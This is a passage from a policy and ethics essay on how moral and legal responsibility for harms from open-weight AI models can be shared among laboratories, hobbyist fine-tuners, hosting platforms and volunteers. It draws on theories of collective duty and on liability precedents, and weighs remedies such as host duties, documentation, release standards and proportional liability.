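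Their most damaging objection is that the model gives too little weight to the past, so someone who ignores an injustice for twenty years owes no more at the end than at the start. A website could ignore complaints about its models every year and begin each new year with a clean record. Young could count past failures as a reason for heavier duties now, but this would bring her model much closer to the liability model.

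### Whether strangers can share a duty

Young's claim that people must act together raises again the question Held asked about bystanders. Sometimes only a group could do what is needed, and the group doesn't exist yet.

Stephanie Collins argues in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) that only agents can have duties to act, and that a crowd of strangers is not an agent. Each stranger instead has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once the group exists, it has the duty to act.

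In a 2019 book, which Gendreau reviewed in *Group Duties* (2020), Collins distinguishes three kinds of groups. "Collectives" have a procedure for making decisions, "coalitions" share a goal but have no such procedure, and "combinations" have neither. An AI company is a collective, supporters of open-weight models are at most a coalition, and the people who happen to upload fine-tunes are a combination. Collins thinks that only collectives have duties as groups, though members of the other two must still respond to one another and try to coordinate.

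Holly Lawford-Smith holds a similar view. She argues that telling "humanity" to stop climate change tells nobody in particular what to do. She thinks individuals should signal that they will act if others will, respond when others signal, and persuade those who are reluctant. This view can seem to misdescribe what went wrong when a group fails to act. If twenty bystanders let a man die whom they could have saved together, their failure to signal to each other hardly seems the main fault. Lawford-Smith accepts this as a drawback of her view.

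Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, argues that strangers can hold a duty together without forming a new agent. In one example, five people witness a car crash. Two must warn the traffic, one must call for help, and two must pull out the driver and give first aid. Because none of them could save the driver alone, none can have that duty individually, but they can have it jointly. She compares this to a dance, which two people do together without becoming a single dancer. If the five witnesses fail, each is responsible as an individual.

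Her view depends on the strangers being able to act together. She therefore denies that everyone on earth has a joint duty to stop climate change, since so many scattered people cannot coordinate. Her 2014 paper *Joint Moral Duties* defends joint duties as a better account than individual duties to cooperate.

Gunnar Bjornsson's *Group duties without decision-making procedures* raises another objection to Collins's view. Strangers on a beach may form a human chain and rescue a swimmer, each following the next person's lead, without adopting a decision-making procedure. A parliament has an elaborate procedure but may take years to use it. If duties require an ability to act in time and for good reasons, the strangers may have more of that ability than the parliament. Collins could perhaps reply that each stranger responds to those reasons but the group itself does not, a defence Bjornsson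 finds comparatively promising.

In practice, both sides would tell people to talk to the others involved and offer to do their part. They disagree more about how to judge failures. If two laboratories offer to hold back a dangerous model and a third refuses, Collins can say that the two have done their duty. On Schwenkenbecher's view, all three have presumably failed in a joint duty, even if only the third is to blame.

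Group size makes a bigger practical difference. In *Structural Injustice and Massively Shared Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher distinguishes cooperative action, in which each person's part depends closely on the others', from distributive action, in which people contribute separately to a shared goal, like neighbours taking turns to clear a beach. Large unorganised groups can often manage distributive action, but she calls their obligations collective only in a fairly weak sense.

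Distributive action suits the task of reducing emissions, but it is a poor way to keep a dangerous file off the internet, because one person can undo everyone else's restraint by uploading it. Thousands of hobbyists could improve the warnings on their models through distributive action, but they would need a hosting platform or a government to make a ban effective.

### Four contributors compared

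The principles give different answers for different contributors. None of the following four wants anyone to come to harm:

- A hobbyist uploads one fine-tune that makes a language model better at finding flaws in software.
- A laboratory releases the third of three open-weight models that are equally good at this.
- A platform hosts thousands of variants of these models.
- A volunteer lends one of the 300 machines used to train a similar model.

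| Principle | Hobbyist | Third laboratory | Platform | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Small, unless attackers prefer this fine-tune | Perhaps nothing alone, but part of a set that matters | Makes every variant easier to find | About a 300th of the work |
| Benefit | Mostly reputation | Customers, investment and reputation | Traffic and fees | Little, unless the run pays |
| Ability to prevent harm | Some, until people copy the file | Great before release, little afterwards | Considerable and continuing | Almost none |
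| Role | Describe the file honestly | Test the model and decide on release | Check files and act on complaints | Few duties, since the organisers run the project |
| Social connection | Shared, with little power | Shared, with much power | Shared, with much power | Shared, with little power |
| Duty to act with others | Weak | Strong, with the other two laboratories | Strong, with other platforms | Modest, such as asking the organisers to test the model |

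The principles give the most similar verdicts on the platform and the volunteer. The platform has substantial duties under every principle. If it is popular, the fact that another site would host the same files is a weak excuse. The volunteer has light duties under every principle, unless they know that the organisers want a dangerous model.

The principles conflict most over the third laboratory. Its release may have made no difference, but once all three models are public, the same reasoning would excuse the other two laboratories as well. The third laboratory still gained from the release, controlled the decision and could have talked to the other two first.

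The hobbyist's case is nearly the reverse. An intruder may use the hobbyist's fine-tuned model to break into a hospital's systems when no other available model would have been good enough. The hobbyist would then be a cause of millions of dollars of damage, but would have gained almost nothing and could neither pay for the damage nor recall the file. The hobbyist therefore owes a great deal if responsibility depends on contribution, but very little if it depends on benefit or ability.

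Barry and Macdonald's distinction between reasons and burdens resolves much of this. Whoever can stop further harm should act first, so the platform should remove a dangerous file even if it is less to blame than anyone else. Contribution and benefit are better guides to who should pay, so the laboratory should pay much of the cost. Blame depends on what each party knew and intended, as the theories of complicity hold.

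A duty based on ability has to apply before the release, because that is when the laboratory has nearly all of its power to prevent harm. A court can order compensation years later, but by then the laboratory can no longer choose whether to release.

### Proposed remedies

Duties on hosts are probably the easiest to introduce, because there are few large platforms and they already control their own sites. *Responsibility follows control* proposes making hosts responsible for the provenance and integrity of files, based on their role and their ability to prevent harm. These duties would help against hidden backdoors and mislabelled copies, but they are too narrow for image models, because an accurate label can help people find a model they can use to abuse a particular actress. Partnership on AI suggested a stronger duty, to moderate models made for producing intimate pictures without consent.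 Hosts can often recognise such a model from its name and tags, but recognising a language model that is dangerously good at hacking takes expert testing, which hosts cannot do for every upload.

Responsibility can also be divided by role through documentation, with each contributor recording what the next one needs to know. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, encourages this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the code calls for developers of open-weight models to provide clear documentation and warnings about risks to downstream users, because these developers can do little to monitor a model after release.

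Good records would make blame fairer, because contributors who had read a warning could no longer plead ignorance. But the records shrink with each generation of models. On Hugging Face, a model's description is on average roughly half as long as its parent's. At that rate, only an eighth of the original length is left after three generations. Hosts could reduce the loss by showing the base model's warnings on every descendant's page, but this would not stop people who ignore them. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence forbade military use.

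Shared release standards would deal with the third laboratory more directly. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous. They propose tiers of openness that depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. This approach assigns responsibility according to the ability to prevent harm, which the developers share because none of them can keep a capability out of reach alone.

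A common standard would give each developer some assurance that the others will be careful, unlike the company policies that loosen when a rival is careless. It would still fail if one capable developer didn't adopt it, and a mistake in the standard would mislead everyone at once. It would also need a fixed baseline for judging new releases. Buytaert would block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools already do, and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. This test would always allow the third laboratory's release, and it would allow every model in a long series if each was only slightly more dangerous than the last.

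A body that tracks total risk could notice how much such a series adds to it. In the earlier example of ten releases, only someone who remembered the starting point would have seen the whole increase. The nearest proposal is in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), which opposes most limits on open models but recommends that governments monitor important trends and emerging risks. If necessary, governments could also require outside evaluations before release and have developers share the results with government testers.

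This too rests on ability, because a public body can see the results from every company, while each company sees mainly its own. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus about managing these risks, so any running total would be a rough estimate. A body with no power to delay a release could also do little to stop the total from rising.

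Proportional liability is based on each party's contribution. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed it for DES, a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. Nobody could tell which manufacturer's pills had caused which injury, so the court allowed manufacturers to be held liable according to their share of the market. The legal theorist Gunther Teubner, whose work Barry and Macdonald describe, proposes extending this approach to business networks, with each member paying according to its share of the network.

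Callahan and Mankin's 2025 estimates of the damage done by each oil company could support a similar scheme for emissions. Around the same time, according to AI Frontiers, lawmakers in California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont tried to establish or widen AI developers' liability for what other people do with their models. These bills also base liability on contribution, but they would hold the developer liable without dividing the damages among the contributors.

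Dividing liability by market share worked for DES because the pills were much the same whoever made them, but AI models differ. If untraceable attacks cost hospitals $10 million and a laboratory's models account for 20% of downloads, the laboratory would owe $2 million. If a new competitor then reduced that share to 15%, the laboratory would owe $1.5 million for the same damage, even if the competitor's model was useless to attackers. As with the Shapley values, the shares would also depend on who was included in the calculation.

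### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

In principle, people can all remain answerable when responsibility is divided among many of them. Finding one person liable doesn't release the others, as the asbestos cases show. But critics may reasonably fear that nobody will be answerable in practice, because people may relax when they know that others are checking.

Suppose a developer, a fine-tuner, a host and a company that builds products each independently catch 40% of dangerous models. Together they catch 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. If each trusts the other three and so catches only 10%, together they catch 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, less than the 40% that one careful checker would catch alone. Each contributor therefore needs a specific task that others can verify, because telling everyone that they share responsibility isn't enough.

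Victims also need someone to pay them. Suppose a laboratory owes a hospital 60% of the damage, a platform owes 30% and an untraceable hobbyist owes 10%. Under strictly proportional liability, the hospital cannot recover the hobbyist's share. Under joint and several liability, which Britain applies to mesothelioma, it could claim the whole sum from either the laboratory or the platform. This is hard on contributors who can pay, but it seems better for a company that took part to bear the risk of a missing contributor than for the hospital to bear it.

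Teubner also suggests a remedy for harm that comes from poor coordination, which is to give every member of a network a legal duty to coordinate with the rest. Barry and Macdonald report his example of French health and social security law, which imposed such a duty in some circumstances and made the members jointly liable for neglecting it. Platforms could have a similar duty to tell each other about models they have removed. A platform that gave no warning about a file could not then blame another site for hosting it.

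### The burden on small and open developers

The other objection is that new duties would crush small developers and strengthen the largest companies. AI Frontiers argues that companies with closed models can comply more easily with licensing and liability rules because they control who uses their models. Developers of open models would face open-ended liability for what strangers do with them, and everyone else might have to rent AI from a few firms, which the essay calls "digital feudalism". Buytaert, who also supports open weights, warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy would protect those laboratories from competition without necessarily making anyone safer.

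According to AI Frontiers, developers had shared over 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2025. Checking each one at $100 would have cost more than $16 million, most of it spent on harmless models. A $500,000 safety evaluation would cost a company with $1 billion in annual revenue 0.05% of that revenue, but it could use up a small laboratory's whole budget.

The objection is much weaker against duties that match ability. A hobbyist can name the parent model and describe the changes in a few minutes, and the platform can supply the form. Only developers whose models come near the most dangerous abilities of open models would need expensive tests. AI Frontiers itself calls requirements for outside evaluation "relatively straightforward". Some of its evidence is also out of date. It said in 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but researchers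 have since used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox.

Governments could lower the cost further by testing small developers' models for free and funding the tests with a levy on the companies that earn most from AI. This would be a better way to apply the benefit principle than trying to trace the profits from each model. Paying the levy should not give those companies any say over the tests of free models that compete with theirs. Even if the tests were free and impartial, a small laboratory whose model failed would lose the money it spent on training, a loss that a large company could absorb far more easily.
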